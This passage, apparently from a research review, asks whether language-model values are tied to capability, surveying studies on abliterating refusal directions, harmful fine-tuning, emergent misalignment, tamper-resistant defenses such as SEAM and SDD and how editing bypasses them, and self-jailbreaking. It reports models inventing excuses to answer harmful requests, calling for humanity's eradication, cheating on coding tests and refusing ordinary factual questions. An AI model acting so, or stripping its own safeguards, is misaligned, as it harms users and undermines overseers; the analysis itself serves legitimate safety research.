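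The models had to answer these questions immediately with a single letter, so the table doesn't rule out a loss in longer reasoning. Qwen3 8B, which is in both studies, lost nothing on MMLU, but its score fell on at least one of the three reasoning tests that Yamaguchi and colleagues ran. They compared the edited model only with the unedited one, so an unrelated edit might have done the same harm.

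Nguyen and colleagues also measured an ability that the edits did affect. For some harmful requests, they forced the opening words of the model's answer. They then asked the model whether it had meant to say what it said, for both forced and unforced answers. A model that can recognize its own answers should answer yes more often when the opening wasn't forced. The table gives the difference between the two rates of yes answers, in percentage points. Zero means the model couldn't tell the answers apart.

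| Model | Original | Refusal edit | Unrelated edit (average of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.6 | −0.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.1 | −1.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.8 | 0.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.1 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.1 | 2.4 | 17.6 |

Qwen3 14B lost 41 points when the researchers edited out its refusals, but this shows only that the ability was fragile, because unrelated edits wiped it out just as thoroughly (see the table's last column). In Llama 3.1 8B, unrelated edits account for about 17 of the 28 points lost. The best evidence that an ability depended on refusal comes from Gemma 3 27B, where unrelated edits did no harm.

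Even that dependence may be weak evidence of integration. When Llama and Gemma models disowned a forced answer, they most often said that it broke a policy or that a safety protocol had failed. They seem to have identified the answer as foreign because they would normally refuse to write it. The task therefore required the commitment that the edit removed.

Editing out a random direction can also be too weak a control, because the model may make little use of that direction. A fairer control would edit out something the model does use, such as its representation of how formal a text is.

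The control matters most when a score has changed. Arditi and colleagues found almost no change in knowledge and mathematics scores, so there is little to explain there, but the losses on TruthfulQA and in the reasoning models might be damage from the edit.

### Changed dispositions

A model's score can change because its disposition, what it tends to do, has changed, even if its ability, what it can do, has not. For example, a student who starts guessing instead of leaving answers blank may get a different mark without having learned or forgotten anything.

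Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for changes in disposition using a task where ability hardly helps. Two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, forecast whether each of 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall over the next week, and the accuracy of such forecasts is close to chance. An edited version of each model forecast the same stocks from the same evidence, for a total of 21,600 forecasts over 18 weeks. The original models never refused the task.

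| Change after the edit | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of a rise, in percentage points | +12.2 | +7.4 |
| 95 percent interval for that change | 8.5 to 16.0 | 5.0 to 9.7 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |

Both edited models were more optimistic in falling markets as well as rising ones, and used fewer words expressing doubt. None of the four versions showed any forecasting skill.

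A careless test could still have shown a gain from removing refusal. In weeks when the market rose, the edited Gemma's forecasts would have earned 0.57 percent, while the original's would have lost 0.04 percent. In weeks when it fell, the edited version's would have lost 0.61 percent, while the original's would have gained 0.05 percent. The main index rose in 12 of the 18 weeks, so a benchmark that scored only profits would have favored the edited model for its optimistic forecasts.

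Fafuła argues that the optimism is a side effect of the edit, since there were no refusals for the edit to remove. If the models had only become less inhibited, both models should also have become more confident, but Gemma became slightly less confident. That is a reasonable argument against reduced inhibition as the explanation, though Gemma's change was tiny. Of the three predictions made in advance, the data confirmed only the one about optimism, and Fafuła settled the list of doubt words after collecting the forecasts.

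The study did not include a model with an unrelated edit, so we can't tell whether removing refusal in particular makes a model optimistic or whether many edits would. A software fault can also be mistaken for an effect of the edit. Fafuła first ran the edited Gemma with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions, and had to discard those forecasts and collect new ones.

In the Swiss court study, the edit changed the model's disposition in a more useful way. An automated judge found that the original Llama had softened or left out explicit details in 12.3 percent of its summaries, compared with 3.7 percent after the edit. Wuhrmann and colleagues treat these figures cautiously, because automated judges often disagreed about what counted as softening and the two models wrote summaries of different lengths. But their own reading confirmed that the original sometimes omitted crucial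 details of an offense that the edited model kept. The original could presumably have included those details, and a court would count leaving them out as worse performance.

A disposition to refuse can hide most of a model's ability. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers planted a concept such as "bread" in the internal state of Gemma 3 27B and asked whether it detected an injected thought. It said yes in 10.8 percent of the trials. With its refusals edited out, it said yes in 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. If the edit had only made Gemma more likely to say yes, false alarms should have risen about as much as correct detections.

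The researchers argue that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts, and that this denial suppressed a real ability. Models that they retrained to affirm such thoughts also detected more of the planted concepts, which supports this explanation without relying on the same edit. The pretrained Gemma reported a planted thought about as often when there was none as when there was one, so it lacked the ability. Later training seems to have produced both the ability and the habit of denial that concealed it. In terms of the removal test, detection improved both when this training was added and when refusal was edited out.

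Gemma 3 27B is also the model in which Nguyen and colleagues found the best evidence that self-knowledge depends on refusal. Editing out its refusals made it worse at recognizing answers forced on it and better at noticing planted concepts. Both tasks seem to require some self-knowledge, but their results support opposite conclusions about whether that knowledge depends on refusal.

### Refusals and the values behind them

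Refusal is a habit that developers train into a model to serve a value, such as avoiding harm. Removing the habit may leave the value in place. A pharmacist whose habit of turning away forged prescriptions was erased would probably still know her pharmacology. That wouldn't show that concern for patients had played no part in how she learned it or in how she advises them.

Researchers are also unsure what these edits remove. Arditi and colleagues concede that the direction they call refusal might represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple name. In one of Yamaguchi and colleagues' examples, the edited Qwen3 8B still noted in its reasoning that blackmail was a crime, and then complied with the request. It could evidently still recognize the harm, but that doesn't show whether it had ever cared about it, and neither would its algebra scores.

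Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, uses political censorship to distinguish a model's ability to recognize a subject from its policy for responding to it. Frank edited the censorship out of four models and asked them about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. In three of the models combined, accurate or partly accurate answers rose from 20 of 32 to 24. These models already contained the facts, and the edit removed a rule against stating them.

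Qwen3 8B reacted differently, describing the wrong event in 39 percent of its 96 answers (for example, Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen) and giving a wrong date in another 20 percent. Only 1 percent of the answers were accurate. Frank attributes this to the model storing its knowledge of the events together with the signal that they were sensitive, so that one edit removed both.

Part of this may be damage from the edits themselves, because the answers came from edits of several strengths and the strongest made the text incoherent. Frank tried unrelated edits, including ones for formality and sentiment, but checked only whether they reduced refusals, not whether they made the answers less accurate. An edit aimed at the model's general safety refusals produced no wrong events, but the model then refused or evaded 58 percent of the questions, so it had fewer chances to make a mistake.

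If Frank's explanation is right, a removal test that used these questions would classify censorship as integrated in Qwen3 8B and imposed in the other three models. That would be a strange conclusion about Qwen3 8B's values, since the more ordinary explanation is that its training stored a rule and some facts in the same place.

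## Retraining that removes safety, and models built to fail when it does

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can also remove a commitment by training the model further. In harmful fine-tuning, they train it to comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. Most models lose little ability this way, but some researchers have designed models to break under such retraining, and this is a serious problem for the removal test.

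### What an ordinary model loses

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, attacked the chat version of Llama 2 7B by retraining it at five strengths. They scored the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 100 and measured ability as average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. The strongest attack raised harmfulness from 5.0 to 77.5 but lowered ability only from 51.6 to 48.9.

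Even that loss of 2.7 points is larger than the loss needed to remove the commitment, which depends on the highest score a model can keep once the commitment is gone. The second-weakest attack raised harmfulness to 78.5 and left ability at 50.2. Some of the remaining loss comes from retraining itself. At the same strength, retraining on harmless examples left ability at 51.2, compared with an average of 50.6 across twenty runs on harmful examples, so the harmful content accounts for about 0.6 points.

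Newer models gave similar results. In Qwen2.5 7B, one attack raised harmfulness from 28.0 to 77.9 and lowered ability from 65.9 to 65.5. The strongest attack made the model hardly any more harmful but cut its ability to 56.2. A tester who tried only that attack would have reported that removing safety lowered ability by 9.7 points instead of 0.4. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI's gpt-oss also kept its ability on benchmarks such as GPQA after retraining reduced its refusals to nearly zero.

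### Models whose values shift more broadly

A model that loses its habit of refusing may keep its other values. Emergent misalignment is a larger change: a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found the effect in helpful-only models too, so it isn't just a loss of refusals.

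If a model's capabilities depended on good values in general, these models should have become much less capable. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on thirteen datasets, including insecure code, bad advice on various subjects and the answers of an evil character. They tested the models on school science, grade-school mathematics and following instructions. On average, the misaligned models lost 1.36 points, while copies trained on the same prompts with good answers gained 0.14.

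A larger shift toward bad behavior did not reliably come with a larger loss of ability. Ministral 3 14B had the largest shift and the largest loss, 6.7 points. But Llama 3.3 70B had the second-largest shift and lost 1.7 points, while Gemma 3 4B had a more moderate shift and lost 5.9. For deception, discrimination, sycophancy and hallucination, the correlation between the rise in the behavior and the change in ability ranged from −0.04 to −0.27. An advocate of integration would predict a negative correlation, but these are weak.

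Some of the lost ability probably came from learning false things. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from a change in values by training copies of two models on incorrect advice and other copies on answers in the voice of an evil character. The evil-character models became much more malicious, but their scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, hardly changed. The incorrect-advice models showed almost no malice but lost accuracy across subject areas. Training on an evil character may still lower scores on other tests, since the evil-character data that Domingues and colleagues used lowered mathematics scores by 6.1 points.

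Short-answer tests can also miss a decline in ability. In the same experiments, Qwen3 8B's share of coherent answers to open-ended prompts fell by 26.5 percentage points, while its ability score rose by 1 point. Domingues and colleagues attribute the incoherence to fine-tuning in general, because it did not consistently track misalignment. Still, a model that gives incoherent answers more often has become worse at something, even if it can pick the right option on a science test.

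The timing of emergent misalignment is further evidence that a model's values and skills can change separately. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained twelve open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two. In the runs where it appeared, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task before their broader behavior changed. Misalignment can also be easy to reverse. In OpenAI's experiments, training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed it in a model that had been trained on insecure code.

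### How SEAM ties ability to refusal

Wang and colleagues measured the harm to ordinary models as a baseline for their defense, SEAM. SEAM prepares a model so that training it to give harmful answers makes it lose the ability to give useful ones.

The method uses two gradients, one for improving the model's harmful answers and one for improving its ordinary answers. As in Young's geometry, a small step along one gradient changes performance on the other kind of answer in proportion to the cosine of *θ*, the angle between the gradients. At 180°, a small step that an attacker takes to improve harmful answers worsens ordinary answers as much as a step of that size can.

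Young takes the angle as a fact about the model, but SEAM's designers set it themselves, by training the model to make this sum as small as possible:

*unlearning term + α × refusal term + β × cos θ*

The last term pushes the angle toward 180°. The unlearning term makes the model worse at producing harmful answers, so an attacker has to move the weights further, which does more damage to the model. The refusal term trains the model to imitate refusals that GPT-4o wrote. Without it, SEAM's own training would probably wipe out most of the model's ability. *α* and *β* weight the second and third terms.

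Reducing cos *θ* directly would require calculating how both gradients change as each of the model's billions of weights changes. Wang and colleagues avoid this by nudging the weights, recalculating the gradients and using the difference as an estimate.

In one experiment, they trained the defense on seven categories of harmful request and attacked it with seven others:

| Attack | Ordinary model, harmfulness | Ordinary model, ability | SEAM model, harmfulness | SEAM model, ability |
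|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| 1 (weakest) | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 2 | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| 3 | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| 4 | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| 5 (strongest) | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

A score of 26.6 is about what guessing would get on four-option questions. The harmfulness score reaches zero because the model can no longer write sentences. In sample answers given after a strong attack, it strings together punctuation and words like "to", "the" and "a".

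A tester who treated this as a removal experiment would find that the SEAM model lost 24.3 points, nine times as much as the ordinary model, and might conclude that its refusals were deeply integrated. A matched control would support that conclusion. At the second strength, harmless retraining left a SEAM model's ability at 51.5, while harmful retraining lowered it to 42.7 on average. The 8.8-point difference comes from the attack on refusal, not from retraining in general.

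But the dependence exists in SEAM, as in the car immobilizer, only because the designers put it there. When Wang and colleagues left out the cos *θ* term, attacks hardly affected the model's ability. The result also depends sharply on the size of *β*. With *β* at 0.0001, a strong attack produced a harmful model that still worked, with a harmfulness of 67.5 and an ability of 47.3. With *β* at 0.001, the same attack produced a useless model, with scores of 0.0 and 25.1. In both cases the model had learned its refusals by copying GPT-4o's. The method doesn't require the model to understand why poisoning people is wrong, let alone to agree.

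The ruined model can barely form a sentence, so it has also lost much more than a useful value. If its ability depended on refusal in the way a proof might depend on honesty, restoring its commitment to refusing should help. Wang and colleagues did not try retraining a ruined model on refusals. They did try to repair one with ordinary examples, using fifty times the computation of the attack, but its score rose only from 24.5 to 25.5.

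SEAM's protection has gaps as well. The weakest attack in the table left a model with a harmfulness of 11.7 and an ability of 49.7, which counts as a successful attack by the thresholds Wang and colleagues set for another experiment. When they edited refusal out of the model instead of retraining it, the attack succeeded 98 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for the ordinary model. They don't report the edited model's ability. If it stayed near 50.9, as earlier results for Llama 2 suggest it might, refusal can be removed with almost no loss of ability. A tester who knew only about retraining would then conclude that the model's ability depends on its commitment to refusing, but would call that commitment imposed after trying editing too.

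### A defense that changes the subject

In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) produce a similar collapse with simpler training. They pair each harmful request with a well-written answer to an unrelated question. For example, they answer a request for help with cyberbullying a child with a description of J.K. Rowling. An attacker who then trains the model to give harmful answers also makes its old answers less likely. Because those answers are examples of good ordinary writing, the attack should damage the model's general ability too.

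These are the MMLU scores for two versions of Llama 2 7B:

| | Original | With SDD | SDD, then harmless retraining | SDD, then harmful retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.9 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 25.8 |
| Chat model | 46.4 | 47.0 | 49.1 | 29.3 |

The comparison doesn't include an original model given the same harmful retraining, so it doesn't show how much of the fall is due to SDD. Most of it probably is, since the undefended Llama 2 lost only a few points in the SEAM experiments, although those attacks used different data.

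SDD is an even starker counterexample than SEAM, because the defended model can give an unrelated answer without refusing. Chen and colleagues also made a version that does refuse, by starting every unrelated answer in the training data with the same refusal "for responsible and ethical reasons". The model gives that explanation because it appeared in every example, and its ability would collapse under attack whether or not ethics played any part in its thinking. *CTRAP* (2025) describes a third defense that degrades a model's core abilities in response to harmful retraining.

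### Could an outside tester tell the difference?

Advocates of the removal test can reply that it should count only dependence that arises because a value helps with the task. Honesty would pass if it helped a model notice a bad step in a proof, and SEAM's refusals would fail. This amendment is sensible but makes the test much harder to run. A developer can read the training code to learn why performance depends on a commitment, but an outside tester may have only the finished model and perhaps an earlier version.

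If the tester had an earlier version of the model, they could check whether adding the value improved performance. SEAM would fail this check because it lowered ability before any attack, by 0.7 points in Llama 2 and by 6.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. But SDD would pass, since it raised the base model's MMLU score by 6.9 points. Harmful retraining then lowered the score by 20 points. These results are more likely due to SDD's training, which supplied thousands of good answers to a base model with little practice in answering questions, than to an integrated value. But an advocate would hope to see the same results from an integrated value. The check could also reject a value that lowered performance when it was added but that the model later came to rely on.

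The pattern of losses might be more informative, because removing a useful value should mainly hurt the tasks it helps with. SEAM's collapse affects almost every ability, which suggests either general damage or a deliberate design. Broad losses are common when people tamper with models. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that when tampering cut a general knowledge score by at least 10 percent, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10 percent in 79 to 89 percent of cases. A loss confined to tasks where the value should help would therefore be unusual.

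Even a selective loss can mislead. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on wrong answers to mathematics problems, mathematics scores fell by 22.6 points and the other two scores changed by less than a point. Learning bad mathematics is enough to explain that drop, without any appeal to values. A designer might also try to tie a commitment to one chosen skill. Wang and colleagues once used mathematics problems instead of general instructions as SEAM's harmless data, and the model's average ability still collapsed to 25.4, but they weren't trying to limit the damage.

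The remaining option is to trace the cause inside the model. Wang and colleagues plotted the gradients from harmful and ordinary training data and found them mixed together in the undefended model but on opposite sides in the SEAM model. A tester with access to the weights could make the same plot, which would show that the model's abilities depend on its values but not why. A useful value could produce the same pattern. If honesty helped with mathematics, training a model to lie would make its mathematics worse, and those gradients would oppose each other too.

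The timing of the dependence is a better clue. A value that helps with a proof has to help while the model is working on the proof, whereas SEAM's trap damages the model when someone retrains it. A tester could therefore suppress the value in the model's internal state during the task, without changing the weights, and see whether the work gets worse.

Researchers can already control some dispositions this way. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment training strengthens internal features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Steering individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They were studying misbehavior, but a tester could steer a model the same way and score its proofs instead.

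This should expose SEAM, but a designer who expected the check could get around it by training a model to write nonsense whenever its internal refusal signal disappears. Its proofs would then fail as soon as the tester suppressed that signal, so the tester would have to trace what the value contributes to the computation. Honesty is doing part of the mathematics if a representation of it flags a doubtful line and the model goes back to fix it, whereas a refusal signal that the model only checks for before continuing adds nothing to the proof.

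## Whether commitments survive training aimed only at ability

If some values help a model perform, this should show up in ordinary training as well as in experiments that try to remove them. Developers often train a finished model further on mathematics or code and reward only right answers. A commitment that helps the model find those answers should survive this training or grow stronger. One that makes right answers less likely should gradually weaken, and one that makes no difference may grow stronger or weaker.

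Young's geometry also implies that ability training should make a model safer if the angle between the safety and ability directions is less than 90°, and less safe if the angle is greater than 90°.

Forgetting complicates the prediction, because training on one subject changes weights that other skills also use and repairs the damage only to skills that the training tasks use. A doctor who moves from Lyon to Boston may lose her French, even though it helped her treat patients for years and never made her a worse doctor. Similarly, honesty that helps a model check long proofs could fade while the model trains on short sums. So a commitment that fades may still have been useful. To check for forgetting, researchers can track another useful ability that the training tasks leave out and see whether it fades too.

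### Models that talk themselves out of refusing

Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests. The models gave unsafe answers less than 5 percent of the time before training in mathematics, science or code, and 60 to 95 percent of the time afterwards, although the training data contained nothing harmful. In some cases, a thousand examples were enough to cause the increase. Huang and colleagues had measured a similar rise in the reasoning models they used to study the safety tax.

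In many of the unsafe answers, the model invented an excuse for the user. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defenses, and then explained how to steal the details. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and found it in 20 to 60 percent of the unsafe answers, depending on the model. In more than 85 percent of these cases, the model's reasoning also included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal. When asked directly, three of the models classified 95 to 99 percent of the requests as unsafe.

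Yong and Bach conclude that this differs from simple forgetting, since the models still knew what was harmful. But a model can keep that knowledge and forget the habit of acting on it. One of their measurements suggests this. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the internal signal for compliance was already high at the end of the user's request, before the model had written any reasoning. The excuses then raised it further. When Yong and Bach had the model rewrite an excuse as a sentence that made none, the increase disappeared.

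Writing out reasoning can also make a model less safe without any change to its weights. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested Qwen3 models that let users turn reasoning on and off. Turning it on raised the share of unsafe answers from 31.7 to 40.8 percent in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and from 18.3 to 20.0 percent in one with 8 billion. Yong and Bach found far larger increases, so most of the effect they measured probably came from training.

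Another of Yong and Bach's experiments suggests that refusing harmful requests had not been making the models worse at reasoning. They repeated the training of the 7-billion-parameter model with 50 safety examples added to the 1,000 reasoning examples. The new model refused more than 95 percent of harmful requests and did no worse at mathematics and science. If refusing had seriously interfered with reasoning, the new model should have done worse at one or the other.

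But the model that lost its refusals reasoned just as well, so the commitment to refuse seems to have made little difference to these tasks either way. We might then expect it to drift up in some models and down in others, but it fell in all nine. The most likely reason is that every training example shows a request followed by an answer. None of the examples involve crime, but they train the model to answer whatever it is asked.

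### Other abilities fade too

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked for forgetting in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They trained two chat models on just 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then measured refusals and several useful abilities. For the last two rows of the table, they used copies they had first trained on the task being measured. All figures are percentages except the news scores, which run from 0 to 100.

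| | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen2.5 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 6.2 | 75.4 | 7.3 | 63.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.6 | 55.0 | 74.3 | 69.7 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 90.9 | 77.4 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| Memory of news articles | 46.2 | 39.8 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

Llama lost its knowledge of science because the training didn't exercise it, not because that knowledge hurt its performance. Refusals could have faded for the same reason, although they faded much faster.

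How quickly a model loses its refusals depends heavily on the training method. Guo and colleagues also used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. After 100 examples, the Llama model fulfilled only 2.4 percent of harmful requests and had lost almost none of its general knowledge. After 5,000, it fulfilled 44.8 percent, while its knowledge score had fallen by only 3 points. So refusal is more fragile than knowledge even under this gentler training.

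Guo and colleagues attribute this to where the model stores its refusals. In their account, the middle layers still represent that a request calls for a refusal, but the last few layers turn this signal into words using a small number of sensitive directions that almost any training disturbs. As evidence, they copied the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9 percent of the preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the final layer's state nearly determines the next word, so copying it comes close to copying the safe model's answer.

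How easily refusals return is better evidence. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled back to zero, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Starting the answer with an apology cut the share from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in one version of Llama, though almost any language model tends to follow "I'm sorry" with a refusal. If refusals come back this easily, the harmless training probably left most of what they depend on in place. This doesn't show that the model needed any of it for other tasks.

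### Why training that starts out harmless can turn harmful

Guo and colleagues tested whether developers can protect refusals by choosing training examples that don't conflict with them. They used two published methods to rank examples by how far each one pushes a model toward harmful answers. Even after training on only the 100 examples with the least conflict, Llama fulfilled between 53 and 71 percent of harmful requests.

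Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical explanation. They assume that safety depends on a few sensitive directions in the space of the model's weights. Let *g* be the gradient of the harmless training, and ∇*g* the table of numbers describing how *g* changes from place to place. After a short training time *t*, the weights have moved by about:

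*−t·g + ½t²·(∇g)g*

If *g* is at right angles to the sensitive directions, the first term does no damage. The second term describes how the training path bends, and it may point into the sensitive directions even when *g* does not. If it does, the distance moved into them grows with *t*². The damage grows with the square of that distance, or *t*⁴, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

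This could explain why refusals seem to fail suddenly, and why defenses that check for conflict only at the start don't work. But the fourth-power law covers only the beginning of training, and only tasks whose paths bend toward the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues tested whether a model becomes more harmful when its weights have moved further along those directions, but they did not test the law itself. In full fine-tuning, their measure mostly distinguished dangerous datasets from safe ones, but two of the dangerous datasets consisted of bad medical and financial advice. It missed the one dangerous dataset made of ordinary instructions, which is the case the theory is meant to explain. It also gave no clear result with LoRA.

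The theory's more basic limitation for the question of values is that its main form can't represent ability training that strengthens a value, as advocates of integration hope it will. That form assumes the model starts out as safe as it can be, so any movement along the sensitive directions counts as damage.

### The same trait can rise or fall

Refusal is only one trait. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they came from on several others. They grouped the reasoning models by how developers had made them: by imitation of worked solutions, by reinforcement learning, or by distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger reasoning model's output. These are averages for each group, in percent:

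| | Chat models | Worked solutions | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of continuations | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped answers | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Correct moral judgments | 59.1 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| Refusals to make a moral judgment | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |

Most of the changes were for the worse, but privacy improved in some models and worsened in others. When given examples of refusing to reveal personal details, the chat models still leaked them 22.4 percent of the time, compared with 5.1 percent for distilled models and 82.7 percent for models trained on worked solutions.

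All three methods aim to improve reasoning. If training's effect on a trait depended on whether the trait helped with reasoning, all three should at least change it in the same direction. The models trained on worked solutions also look generally damaged, since they refused about three quarters of ordinary factual questions as well.

Kini and colleagues suggest that traits degrade because training changes a model's behavior a lot, and the models that changed most did tend to degrade most. But the amount of change doesn't determine whether behavior gets better or worse. On the toxicity prompts, a small distilled model changed slightly more than a comparable one trained by reinforcement learning, yet distilled models were on average barely more toxic than the chat models.

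Researchers also disagree about reinforcement learning. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers improves reasoning without making models less safe. But two of the models in Yong and Bach's study were trained to reason with reinforcement learning alone, and they lost their refusals like the rest.

The closest thing to pure ability training starts from a base model, which hasn't been trained to refuse requests and so has no such habit to lose. Latif and colleagues tested versions of the open model OLMo 3 that its developers had trained this way. On SORRY-Bench, a test of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0 percent of the time, the version trained on mathematics 35.1 percent and the version trained on code 25.7 percent. These results could hint that learning to program makes a model a little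 safer, but a model that has practiced only code may also have become worse at writing what a harmful request asks for. On another safety test, the mathematics version was less safe than the base model.

### Values that go in during pretraining

If refusals fade because developers add them late in training and only superficially, an obvious remedy is to start earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. For one model, about 1 percent of the training text was invented documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. The researchers then posed thousands of two-option dilemmas, such as whether to make a successor model loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The model trained on these documents chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for a model trained without them. On dilemmas from sources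 that the documents didn't cover, the figures were 6 and 40 percent.

Much of the difference between the two models survived later training. Both went through the same fine-tuning on conversations, which included safety examples. When they were then prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, one model chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time and the other 34 percent. The documents also worked when the researchers added them only in the last 1 percent of base-model training, so starting early mattered less than the idea suggests.

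The average score on seven ability tests was 49 percent without the documents and 45 to 47 percent with them, an alignment tax of 2 to 4 points. The model trained on the documents throughout pretraining lost 11 points each on an easy science test and a test of physical common sense. Those trained on them only near the end lost 2 points on average and did slightly better at grade-school mathematics. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be chance.

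Some supporters hope to go further and tie malice to incompetence during pretraining, so that anyone who brought out a malicious character would get a stupid one. An attacker might get around this by asking the model to play a brilliant villain. The existing models offer little protection. When the researchers trained them on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all became broadly misaligned, including the one that had been best aligned beforehand.

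### Rewarding good character alongside ability

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried a different remedy in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They kept the usual reinforcement learning but replaced 5 percent of its data with realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They also trained a baseline model on the usual data alone, with the same amount of computation.

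The trait model scored higher than the baseline on 44 of 53 alignment and health tests built independently of the training data, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3. When the 5 percent covered only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including one for cheating on impossible programming tasks. The trait model refused more often, 2.7 percent of the time in everyday chats compared with 1.5 percent for the baseline. But it still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused.

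Its abilities improved too:

| Test, in percent | Baseline | Trait model | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 71.5 | 76.2 | −4.7 |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT) | 66.2 | 71.0 | −4.8 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 23.4 | 30.5 | −7.1 |
| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 | −1.2 |

The gains in science and software are too large to be chance, and they are the kind of negative alignment tax that advocates of integration have been hoping for. The software gain has a plausible explanation, since a model that cheats less may write more code that works. When a user wanted a classifier to score well on a test, the baseline suggested code that just returned a high score, whereas the trait model tried to improve the classifier.

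However, like honesty, several of the traits are partly skills, and those skills could raise a model's ability scores whether or not it cares about anyone. Training on the conversations may also have raised the scores. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a third model on the same conversations but rewarded it only for being generally helpful. It showed no significant improvement on a sample of ten alignment and health tests, so the alignment gains came from rewarding the traits. They left this model out of their comparison of abilities, so the cause of the ability gains is still unknown.

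The traits also resisted prompts and training meant to undermine them. A prompt telling the model to act as a careless medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but the trait model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. Prompts asking for careful advice helped both about equally, so the trait model hadn't just become harder to steer. After training on bad medical advice, the trait model's score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues didn't train the ordinary baseline on the bad advice, so they acknowledge that long reinforcement learning of any kind might produce this resistance.

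None of this directly tests whether the traits would survive ability training without being rewarded. Rewards for good character made up 5 percent of the data throughout, so they could have reversed any loss as it happened. A direct test would continue training the finished trait model on the usual data alone. If its truthfulness then held steady or rose, that would be serious evidence for the prediction.

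### Usefulness or wide training

Even then, a value might last because earlier training had spread it widely and not because it was useful. A habit practiced in thousands of situations may depend on many weights, and later training would have to change a lot of them to remove it.

*Alignment Pretraining* comes closest to separating these explanations. After fine-tuning, the researchers trained their models on another 728 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The model previously trained on text about well-behaved AI systems stayed about as aligned as before. The reasoning behind the persistence prediction implies that its values helped with the questions or the code, or at least didn't interfere, but adding those values had lowered its scores.

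The models that started this stage with higher rates of misaligned choices are more informative, because they kept those rates too. If survival showed that a disposition helps with Python, then both willingness and unwillingness to deceive people would have to help. The training much more likely changed neither. The pressure to change may have been weak, because the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions during pretraining, and the fine-tuning did not include the kind of reasoning training that weakened refusals in Yong and Bach's models.

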